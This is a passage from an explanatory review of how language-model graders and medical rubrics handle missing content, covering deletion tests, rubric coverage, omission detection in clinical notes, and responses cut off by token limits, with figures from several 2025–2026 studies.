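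The tester can separate them by recording the verdict on every criterion before and after the deletion. Someone first has to decide which criteria depended on the deleted sentence, and preferably before seeing the verdicts. If the tester instead infers coverage from the criteria whose verdicts changed, the grader's oversights will look like gaps in the rubric. Each case then falls into one row of this table:

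| Did a criterion depend on the deleted sentence? | Verdict before | Verdict after | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | The rubric has a gap, or the sentence was worth nothing |
| Yes | Met | Not met | The grader noticed the loss |
| Yes | Met | Met, and other text satisfies it | The grader is right |
| Yes | Met | Met, but nothing satisfies it | The grader is wrong |
| Yes | Not met | Not met | There were no points to lose, so the case shows nothing about the grader |

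For a criterion that remains met, a person has to read the shortened answer to choose between the two possible rows. Leaving this to the same grader would be risky because the test is meant to check that grader's reading of the text.

Separate verdicts also reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the total, just as separate scores for accuracy and completeness do.

Judging each criterion in a separate call to the grader is safer, because its verdict on one can't influence the next. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It requires many more calls. HealthBench rubrics average 11.45 criteria, so each pair of answers needs about 23.

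### How often the rubric has no matching criterion

Farrow and colleagues put one medical error into each of many answers written by OpenAI's o3 and compared the rubric scores before and after. They used 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication and the omission of a critical step. The model that wrote the errors wasn't given the rubric, so the criteria didn't necessarily cover them. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed a sample of 117 cases, and two of them reviewed each case independently. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or the patient's care, and the two reviewers of a case agreed 69.2% of the time.

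On all three benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested, the score most often stayed the same after the deletion. On HealthBench, the paired win rate (which they call a paired AUROC) was 0.599, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which contains clinicians' own questions. That benchmark averages only 2.16 criteria per question, so many errors don't affect any criterion.

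Several results suggest that the rubrics caused most of the ties. Farrow and colleagues had two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, score 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs again, and a tie was still the most common outcome for each. If the original grader had been careless, a different one should have broken many of the ties, though graders that miss the same errors could also produce this pattern. Criteria written for the specific question had a paired win rate of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for generic criteria that the benchmark reuses across questions. Adding criteria unrelated to the error didn't help.

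Farrow and colleagues tested coverage more directly on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers from another dataset. The rubrics were very detailed, and 79% of their criteria checked specific facts. When they removed those criteria and left the answers unchanged, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39% and the paired win rate fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Some of the extra ties must come from having so few criteria left, since scores with fewer possible values tie more often, but that seems unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

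Rubrics may do better on omissions than these totals imply, because the totals combine omissions with 12 types of error that mostly alter or add something. A positive criterion states what an answer should contain, so it is designed to check for missing content. It is easier for a rubric author to foresee that an answer about burns should mention when to see a doctor than to foresee every wrong water temperature the answer might give. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often covered foreseeable errors, such as recommending the wrong treatment, but seldom covered wrong doses and thresholds.

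However, the remedy they tried for unanticipated errors is of little use for omissions, because a deleted sentence leaves no claim to look up. They had a model break 380 tied answers into separate claims and check each against search results. The model picked out the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. They did not include omissions in this test.

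*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used language models to check medical rubrics for eight kinds of flaw. GPT-5.4 flagged 97.7% of the 525 HealthBench Professional rubrics as lacking a criterion for something the user's prompt implied. A majority vote of five models flagged 89.1%.

Both figures are probably less reliable than they look. No clinician checked the labels, and the five models often disagreed about which rubrics and criteria had which flaws. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa (maximum 1), was between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the flaw. A determined reader can also find something missing from almost any rubric with two criteria. Still, the figures make it plausible that many deletions from answers on this benchmark would affect no criterion.

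Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, tried to close such gaps automatically. Their system searches trusted medical sources, breaks what it finds into single facts, and writes a rubric for the question from those facts and the user's request. Before anyone grades an answer, it compares the draft rubric with the list of facts and adds whatever is missing.

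The test of the rubrics paired good answers from HealthBench with copies in which GPT-4.1 had made one clinically important change. Some changes deleted information, such as a warning sign or a contraindication. Others made the advice less urgent or added false reassurance. With the new rubrics, the grader preferred the intact answer 7.8 percentage points more often than with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step. The average difference in score between the two answers rose from 4.972 to 8.658 points, and the AUROC was 0.977.

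This result is very different from the 0.599 that Farrow and colleagues found for HealthBench's own rubrics, but the tests differed in more than their rubrics. The grader here saw both answers in the same prompt, which makes a missing warning easier to spot. According to Farrow and colleagues, the model that made the changes also had instructions to contradict a target rubric. If so, a criterion already covered the error, and the test mainly measures what a grader can do under that condition. The reported totals don't separate the deletions from the other changes.

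A broad criterion such as "The answer is complete" covers every omission in principle, so a tester who counts it as coverage will classify almost every unchanged score as the grader's mistake. But the grader has to work out what a complete answer would contain. In Farrow and colleagues' test with a generic rubric, success depended heavily on which model did the grading, and the differences between models shrank as the rubrics became more specific. The broad criterion for completeness contributed little. Most of the answer pairs in that test differed in what they asserted rather than in how much they covered, so this is only weak evidence about deletions.

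### Criteria that combine several requirements

A criterion can also still be met after a sentence it covers is deleted. Many medical rubrics give points for "at least one of the following", so an answer that includes three items from the list keeps its points if two are deleted. Suppose a criterion of this kind is worth 6 points and lists three warning signs, and the original answer mentions all of them. The table shows the correct score as the tester deletes them one by one.

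| Wording of the criterion | 3 signs left | 2 left | 1 left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of the following" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| "All of the following" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three separate criteria worth 2 points each | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With the first wording, two of the three deletions should leave the score unchanged. With the second, only the first deletion should lower it.

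Dixit and Hosseini took criteria that require "at least one" or "all" of several items, split them into separate criteria, and had the same grader score the same answers again. On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered and graded, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient between runs, both changes would have gone in the same direction.

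Of the 219 "at least one" criteria that could be split into separate items, 52 had an answer that satisfied exactly one item. Deleting that item should remove all the points for the criterion. An answer that satisfies several items should keep the points until the last of them is deleted, so the effect of deleting an item depends on what else the answer contains.

Separate criteria suit a deletion test better because each deletion can lower the score, but that doesn't make them better for ordinary grading. As Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge, a physician may have written "at least one" because one warning sign is enough, and splitting the criterion would then penalise good answers for being brief. A tester can use the split version to check what the grader notices and keep the original for the official score. In Dixit and Hosseini's comparison of six models, splitting changed the scores by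 a few points without changing the ranking.

### Verdicts that don't follow the text

The remaining explanation for an unchanged score is that the grader marks a criterion as met whatever the answer contains. To look for this, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small classifiers to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. The classifiers did better than chance.

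That alone doesn't show that the graders are bad, because even an excellent grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. Most answers to medical questions probably meet a criterion such as "uses clear language", while few will state a particular dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they changed only one thing.

The first test kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria. It used a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers by two small models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and people looked over the rewrites. A grader that uses the criterion should usually reverse its verdict too, but the grader did so in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

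In the second experiment, Mistral-7B wrote two answers for the same criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The grader gave the expected opposite verdicts in 37.7% of 493 pairs. This is closer to a deletion test because the criterion stays fixed while its support in the answer disappears.

If the grader ignores the text this often, that alone could explain a low detection rate, even if the rubric has no gap. But these figures overstate the problem in at least two ways.

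Reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to give the right dose, and the reversed version requires it to give a wrong one. An answer that mentions no dose fails both, so a correct grader should fail it both times. This must be common when the answers come from small models that leave a lot out. It could help explain the lower figure for Gemma, if its answers omitted the relevant detail more often, though Bagaria and colleagues don't test this. A tester can avoid the problem by reversing "mentions the dose" into "does not mention the dose", because exactly one of those is true of any answer.

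The second experiment has a similar weakness because a small model may fail to write an answer that satisfies a medical criterion. Bagaria and colleagues checked the quality of the pairs, but they acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures.

The more important limit is that all the verdicts came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the experiments don't show whether the large models of 2026 would behave the same way. Dixit and Hosseini's results give some reason to think they wouldn't. The models in that study disagreed widely about the flaws in the rubrics but agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88. That agreement would be surprising if each model were ignoring the answer, although it could also occur if they all guessed in the same way from the wording of the criterion. A more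 direct test would repeat the second experiment with a current grader and delete the supporting sentences from a good answer instead of having a small model write a bad one.

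## Why missing content is harder to detect than wrong content

On the FBI benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo missed most of the removed facts but caught most of the calculation errors. Researchers have since found the same gap with newer graders and better controls. This is partly because a grader can check a wrong statement that appears in the answer, but has no text to check when a fact is missing.

If the burn answer lacks only the advice about seeing a doctor, every sentence in it is correct, and checking them all turns up nothing. To find the omission, the grader has to do three other things:

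1. Work out what the answer should contain.
2. Search the whole answer for each of those items, allowing for different wording.
3. Decide whether an item it can't find is important enough to lower the score.

A failure at any step hides the omission. Suppose a grader checks for the missing item 60% of the time, correctly finds it absent in 90% of those cases, and treats the absence as important in 80% of the remaining cases. It will mark down only 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, of the incomplete answers, which is lower than its success rate at any single step.

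To notice missing content, a grader must first work out what the response should contain, and the difficulty of this depends on what the grader receives. If the request is for five tips, the grader can count them. A reference answer contains the required points. A source document contains them too, but mixed with much that the response can leave out. With only an open question, the grader has to come up with the required points itself.

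Language models are worse at listing everything that belongs in a set than at judging whether a given item belongs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on both tasks, using problems whose complete set of acceptable answers was known. From the smallest model to the largest, scores for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while scores for listing rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap never fell below 0.25. The study also found that when models reviewed answer keys, wrong entries were six to seven times as detectable as missing ones. A review that mostly removes wrong entries leaves a key whose remaining faults are mainly omissions, which is a reason to be careful with rubrics that one model wrote and another checked.

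### Finding missing text with the original in view

A model that could see the original text would find every deletion if the only difficulty were knowing what should be there. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asking them to list exactly what was missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to computer code. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

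The best-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F-measure of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with reasoning, averaged 69.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

Fu and colleagues then tested three models on finding inserted lines instead of removed ones. With poems, all three scored about 99.5% on insertions. On removals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%. The comparison favours insertions, though, because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and would stand out in a poem or code. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose in a medical note, are less conspicuous, so the gap for them may be smaller.

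Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input as it writes, gives weight to positions in the text, and deleted text, unlike inserted text, leaves no position behind. To test this, they marked each deletion with "<missing line>". The average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the other two models' averages rose even more in relative terms.

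That result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The marker also shows the model where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a human reader just as much. And it is no use in grading, because someone would have to know where the gap was before inserting it.

Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often than long ones as it reproduces the text. The measure may also contribute, because a model that wrongly lists five lines in every document has a precision of 50/55 when it finds 50 real omissions but only 5/10 when it finds five.

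Later results suggest that this type of model can do the task. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) used AI agents to rebuild published benchmarks from their descriptions, and tested Claude Sonnet 4 on two rebuilt versions of this benchmark. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers in both versions, but on code it scored 23.4% in one and 44.7% in the other.

The model scored low on code because it reported too many lines as missing, not because it overlooked deletions. It found 92.6% of the missing lines in one version and 99.9% in the other, but it listed an average of 26 and 13 lines per document when fewer than four were missing. The version with the better score used the original prompt, which directs attention to the changed lines of code. A grader with this fault would detect nearly every omission but also report many that don't exist.

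The good results on poems and numbers depended on how the researchers ran the benchmark. When they first ran the whole benchmark, the overall scores were 58.6% and 71.3%. They then ran the examples in batches of 80, checked that none was missing or out of order, and reran the batches that failed. The scores rose to 91.6% and 96.1%. They report that in the first run the model had failed to follow its instructions on long prompts, which is a different problem from not recognising a gap.

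Even a perfect score here would not show that a model can grade for completeness. Fu and colleagues point out that they deleted exact lines and showed the model both the original and the shortened text, whereas a grader usually has to notice a missing idea without an intact copy to compare against.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested graders in this harder situation. Their graders read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note written from it. The transcript contains everything the note should record, but the grader has to pick out the important facts and look for each one in the note.

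A language model first listed the facts that each transcript established, without seeing any note. Three further model calls checked the list for unsupported, trivial or missing items. The researchers tested the method on 30 consultations they had written themselves. On the 27 whose lists passed the checks, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down. They used the lists to repair the clinicians' notes, and the repaired notes served as the original responses, or "clean twins".

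Each damaged copy has one planted fault. The main evaluation used 495 pairs from 112 consultations. In 202 of them the fault is a commission error, either an addition or an alteration. In the other 293 it is an omission, which leaves one of three traces:

- No trace of the fact remains (150 pairs).
- A fragment of the statement remains, or a hint right beside it (86 pairs).
- A restatement of the whole fact remains elsewhere in the note (57 pairs).

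All eight grader designs used the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first. The designs varied the instruction, the answer format and the number of attempts, with two options for each. One instruction was to check faithfulness, meaning that the transcript supports everything in the note, and the other was to check both faithfulness and completeness. The table gives the paired win rate, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

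| Instruction | Answer | Attempts | Commission errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Both | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Both | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Both | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
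| Both | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The first four rows are weak evidence of a failure, because deleting content should not change a faithfulness score here, so 0.5 is the correct result. The last four rows are the fair test, because those graders had instructions to look for missing information. They still scored only 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions, compared with 0.792 to 0.939 on commission errors.

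The best design scored the damaged note lower in only 43% of the omission pairs, in large part because it gave both notes the same score in 41%. In the remaining 16%, it scored the damaged note higher.

Its results also depended on what the deletion left behind and how much the fact mattered:

| Type of omission | Paired win rate of the best design |
|---|---|
| No trace remains | 0.690 |
| A fragment remains | 0.607 |
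| A restatement remains | 0.526 |
| Critical fact | 0.683 |
| Supporting fact | 0.586 |
| Peripheral fact | 0.568 |

The complete removals are the clearest evidence of the asymmetry, because the fact is definitely gone. The best design scored 0.690 on them, which is lower than any of the eight designs scored on commission errors.

The restatements are more debatable, since a grader can be right to ignore the loss of redundant content. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs in their full dataset, the surviving mention is under a different heading. For example, an examination finding might disappear from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it, so a clinician who looked in the usual place would not find it. But in 37 of the 61 pairs, the missing fact survives in the assessment and plan, where anyone who read the whole note would see it. So the grader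 is wrong only if the note has to record each fact in its proper section.

Without the intact note for comparison, as in ordinary use, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. The yes-or-no design with eight attempts and both instructions flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission and 32.1% of the complete ones, so neither design would be much use to a clinic.

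### How far the asymmetry generalises

The commission errors were built in an earlier round than most of the omissions, so they might have been easier to detect. To check this, Fox and colleagues restricted the omissions to those built by a single method, which made the gap slightly larger. They also ran the best design on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with physician-labelled errors, where its AUROC was 0.811, compared with 0.575 on the omissions. No comparable set of physician-labelled omissions was available, so the omission results still depend on the researchers' own fact lists.

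A Gemini model showed the same pattern. On two of the eight designs, with the same prompts, it scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commission errors but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. With the better design, it flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the complete ones, which the GPT model never did. How many omissions a grader catches therefore varies between models, though the Gemini model also used some reasoning, which its provider doesn't allow users to turn off.

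People may not find omissions harder to detect than factual errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This is only weak evidence that the difference is specific to language models, because the task was different and the physicians missed most faults of both kinds.

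### What didn't help

If an omission leaves the grader nothing to check, asking the same open question in a different way should not help much. Fox and colleagues found roughly this. They tried asking about completeness, using a numerical scale, and asking eight times, and each change raised the paired win rate on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average.

One grader in commercial use was instructed that omissions were not errors. Removing that instruction did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. This was the best result from a wording change, but the paired win rate was only 0.556.

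The researchers also used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly has a language model rewrite the grader's prompt and keeps the versions that score better. None of the gains held up on consultations the optimiser had not seen. But the grader ran every candidate prompt without reasoning, which mattered. One winning prompt told it to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each, which is hard to do without writing out intermediate steps.

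### Turning an omission into a list of checks

The methods that worked replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built one as a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There are about 39 on average.
2. A second model call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
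3. The grader decides for each fact whether the note contains it, and takes a second look at those it judged absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other method reran the optimiser's prompt with a generous reasoning allowance. It did the listing and checking in one call and returned a score out of 10. It flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

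| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Paired win rate, omissions | Paired win rate, commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.670 | 0.978 |

Both did better on critical omissions. The pipeline flagged 39.7% of them and the single prompt flagged 58.9%. The pipeline cost $0.45 per note, or $0.14 when several notes on the same consultation shared the first two steps. The single prompt cost $0.046 per note, but it returns only a number, whereas the pipeline names the missing fact.

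The last step of the pipeline matters as much as the list. A simpler rule that flags notes containing less than a set share of the facts can easily miss an omission, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers that share by only 2.6 percentage points, and even the complete notes averaged 95.3%. On a subset of 151 pairs held out from the optimiser, this rule caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Both rules used the same verdicts and flagged 2.1% of the complete notes.

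Flagging a note for any absent fact would fail for the opposite reason. If the grader judges each of n facts absent with probability q when the note is in fact complete, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

assuming that the errors are independent. With 38 facts, an error rate of just 1% produces a false alarm on 32% of complete notes. A cruder recipe that checked about 62 unfiltered facts flagged 98.7% of them. When Fox and colleagues extended the pipeline's rule to supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

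### Which part of the method does the work

Fox and colleagues separated the effects of the list, the individual checks and the extra computation on the same 151 pairs. An ordinary grader that gave one score without reasoning had a paired win rate of 0.570 on omissions. The other results were:

| Change | Paired win rate on omissions |
|---|---|
| Add the list of facts to the prompt | 0.634 |
| Allow extensive reasoning | 0.670 |
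| Do both | 0.699 |
| Give a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, so a grader that knows what should be in the note can still fail to check every item or to reflect the result in its score. Several of these figures come from a single run, and the ordinary grader's runs varied between 0.508 and 0.603, so the exact shares are uncertain. Reasoning also improved the detection of commission errors, so it didn't close the gap between detecting those and detecting omissions.

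The pipeline might do well only because it looks for the kind of fact the researchers chose to delete, since it and the method that built the test use the same model to list facts from the transcript. The cruder recipe is evidence against this. It used different prompts and a different model for listing the facts, yet its share of facts covered still gave a paired win rate of 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician who didn't know which verdict came from which grader also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes selected from those where it and the best ordinary grader disagreed. But ten cases are few, and the physician was one of the study's authors, who build evaluation tools commercially.

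### What the checks still miss

Neither method can detect that a fact is missing from its section when it appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for complete notes. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would show that a fact is in the wrong place, but they have not tested this.

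The pipeline is also poor at detecting commission errors, because adding a false statement to an answer doesn't remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list. The single prompt doesn't have this weakness, but a developer who used the pipeline would need a second grader for faithfulness.

Real notes were harder to grade than the constructed ones. On 261 notes from three commercial products, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those an earlier review had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the review had missed, but most clinics would find these rates hard to work with. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary grader flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the single prompt's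 remaining advantage was mostly fewer false alarms.

When the pipeline did flag a note with a verified omission, its report usually named the fact that the reviewers had found missing (34 of 45 notes, according to an automatic comparison of the wording).

### When no source lists the required content

To judge whether a medical chatbot's answer is complete, a grader has to use the question and its own medical knowledge to work out what the patient needs to know, because there is no transcript to compare the answer with. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with clinicians on this task.

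The researchers used 540 answers from MedExpert, a dataset on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and 1,281 from HealthBench. In MedExpert, clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how harmful the omission was. An answer counted as incomplete if it had at least one omission worse than mild, and 34% did. In HealthBench, an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than 75% of the physicians' positive criteria, and 77% did. GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met, so the "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench partly reflect a model's judgment.

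Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training, each graded the answers using a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist written for the question. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, with the highest from GPT-5 Mini using the five-point scale on HealthBench. On MedExpert, no combination of model and grading method scored above 0.56, and medical training gave no advantage.

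Using such a grader to decide which answers clinicians need to read would save a hospital's clinicians no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, they would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, compared with 90% if they chose answers at random.

Prompts with worked examples and an instruction to search for omissions made the graders much more likely to call an answer incomplete. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini caught 57% of the incomplete answers, up from 39%. But its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, because it also flagged more of the complete ones. Llama had previously called almost every answer complete, and its AUROC on the same task rose from 0.53 to 0.63, so the examples may have helped it.

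DeLucia and colleagues excluded the results for graders that used the physicians' checklists on HealthBench, where the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.93. GPT-4.1 had applied the same checklists to produce the "correct" verdicts, so these figures mainly show that language models agree with one another once they have the checklist. They are weak evidence of whether the models agree with clinicians, though they do fit the finding from clinical notes that a checklist makes the task much easier.

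### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

A grader can also call an answer incomplete without noticing what a clinician found missing. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The grader marked the answer down too, but for not saying when to stop exercising or which conditions make lifting unsafe.

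DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to compare the grader's and clinician's reasons in 8,725 cases where both called an answer incomplete. The grader and clinician named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, named partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and raised entirely different concerns in the other 30.2%. The comparison ignored any extra omissions the grader reported, so these did not lower the measured agreement. However, GPT-5 Mini assigned the labels after seeing only a few human-labelled examples, and the line between "same" and "partly overlapping" is a matter of judgement.

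If a developer used the grader's comments to revise the answer about weights, the new version would cover preeclampsia but still lack the warning the clinician wanted. A deletion test that records only the score has a similar weakness. The grader may lower a shortened answer's score because of a different gap that was already in the original, so the tester should check whether the grader's explanation names the deleted content.

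### Grader error or a different standard

DeLucia and colleagues conclude that graders and clinicians apply different standards of completeness. Their data support this better for some disagreements than for others.

In 3,440 cases, the grader called an answer incomplete and the clinician did not. Depending on the rubric, 50% to 81% of these cases involved information that GPT-5 Mini classed as useful but not essential to answering the question safely. Many of these disagreements plausibly reflect different standards rather than misreadings by the grader. For example, a grader might require every answer on exercise in pregnancy to list the warning signs, which would make answers longer than most clinicians think patients need.

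In the 8,759 cases where only the clinician called the answer incomplete, the most common failure, accounting for 49% to 77% of them, was that the grader's explanation didn't mention the omission. This looks more like an oversight than a difference in standards, since a grader with a different standard could have mentioned the gap and called it minor. But graders don't necessarily list every gap they consider unimportant, so leaving one out doesn't prove they missed it.

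The prompts with worked examples give some idea of how the two mix. With the three-point scale, the share of these cases in which the grader showed no awareness fell from 77.0% to 49.9%. The share in which it mentioned the omission but dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points. So even when graders noticed an omission, they often gave it less weight than the clinician did. (These shares leave out the omissions that the grader noticed and took seriously, because in those cases it agreed with the clinician.)

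If a clinician considers a missing warning dangerous and the grader considers it minor, their standards differ, and one of them is probably wrong about the risk. No one can say which until the standard is explicit. In Fox and colleagues' study, two language models that graded the importance of facts without a written rubric agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a rubric. Two clinicians who used the same rubric gave the expected grade to 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

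Even with a rubric, a judgement of importance can change with the context. The physician in that study regraded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical. At first, without seeing the pipeline's grades, the physician agreed on only one. After reviewing the context and the grades, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten clinically significant.

A tester who knows which fact was deleted from a response can investigate an unchanged score by asking the grader whether the response states that fact and whether the task requires it. If the grader answers that the fact is present, it has misread the response. If it answers that the fact is absent but not required, the grader and the tester disagree about standards, and the tester can settle this by adding the requirement to the rubric. If it answers that the fact is absent and required, it can recognise the omission when asked about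 it but did not check for it unprompted. The second question may suggest that the fact is important, so the tester should also ask it about some unimportant facts.

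## Outputs cut short in ordinary use

In a deletion test, the tester knows what is missing from a response. Responses can also be cut short unintentionally in ordinary use, and the grader usually receives the text with no note that it was cut.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It normally stops by producing a special token that marks the end. But the developer also sets a maximum number of tokens, and the software stops the model at that number, even in the middle of a word. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model has no information about it and can't shorten its answer to fit.

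### How software records a cut

The software that runs a model usually reports why a response ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents a field that reads "end_turn" if the model finished naturally and "model_context_window_exceeded" if the response filled the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. An older page, Anthropic's *handling stop reasons*, covers "max_tokens", which means the response reached the limit set by the developer. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* documents an equivalent field, which gives the reason for an incomplete response as "max_output_tokens" or "content_filter". Many evaluations record a finish reason of "length" when a response is cut off by a length limit.

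This record can be missing. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that GPT-5 left the `incomplete_details` field empty every time it hit the output token limit, although GPT-5 mini filled it in correctly.

Evaluators can also fail to save the stop reason. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation, but its original data contained no stop reasons. The researchers had to run models again to find out how often the output limit had cut off an answer. Their scripts had also shortened the saved answers to 200, 300 or 500 characters, so a saved answer could lack an ending that the model had written.

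### Three kinds of cut-off response

A stop reason shows that the response reached the limit, but not what is missing from it. Three different things can happen to the burn answer.

The limit may cut off the answer itself, so that the text ends at "See a doctor if the". The correct score is 11 out of 15, the same as if a tester had deleted the whole sentence, but here the grader can see a clue in the broken ending.

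Alternatively, the model may finish all six sentences and then keep writing until it reaches the limit. The answer contains all the advice, so it still earns 15 points for content, but a grader that scores relevance or concision has good reason to mark it down. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, reports this problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached a limit of 7,168 tokens in 12% to 13% of its responses. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never reached it. Gemini wrote two to three times as much as they did for the same prompts, and it sometimes repeated a single character until it reached the limit.

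Finally, there may be no answer at all. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and both count toward one token limit. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the user sees a blank response. In a forum post, *Responses API* (2026), a developer described a response that had consumed output tokens and had the status "incomplete" but contained only reasoning.

A program can identify a blank response, but telling an unfinished answer from a finished one with extra text requires someone to read it, or at least a check for the required content. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding tasks, ran such a check. Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs, but only 35 runs ended without any code. At least 115 of the 150 had therefore produced some code, so an evaluator who assumed that every run that reached the limit had no answer would have been wrong about most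 of them.

### Finished feedback followed by rambling

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, from October 2026, shows how current graders react to responses that reached a token limit. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give feedback to dental hygiene students, making three versions of each with different amounts of training data. Every version responded to the same 200 scenarios. The researchers limited each response to 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of a training response.

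The Granite model never reached the limit. The Qwen model reached it 35 times, 24 after training on 2,000 examples and 11 after training on the full set. Five graders scored every response, unedited, on seven metrics. The researchers compared the 35 truncated responses with the other 365 from the same two versions of the Qwen model. The table gives average scores on three of the metrics, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the truncated responses second.

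| Grader | Instruction following | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.816 → 0.636 | 0.990 → 0.607 | 0.854 → 0.800 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.864 → 0.693 | 0.992 → 0.979 | 0.947 → 0.914 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.992 → 0.629 | 0.998 → 0.629 | 0.939 → 0.892 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.955 → 0.271 | 0.981 → 0.436 | 0.846 → 0.829 |
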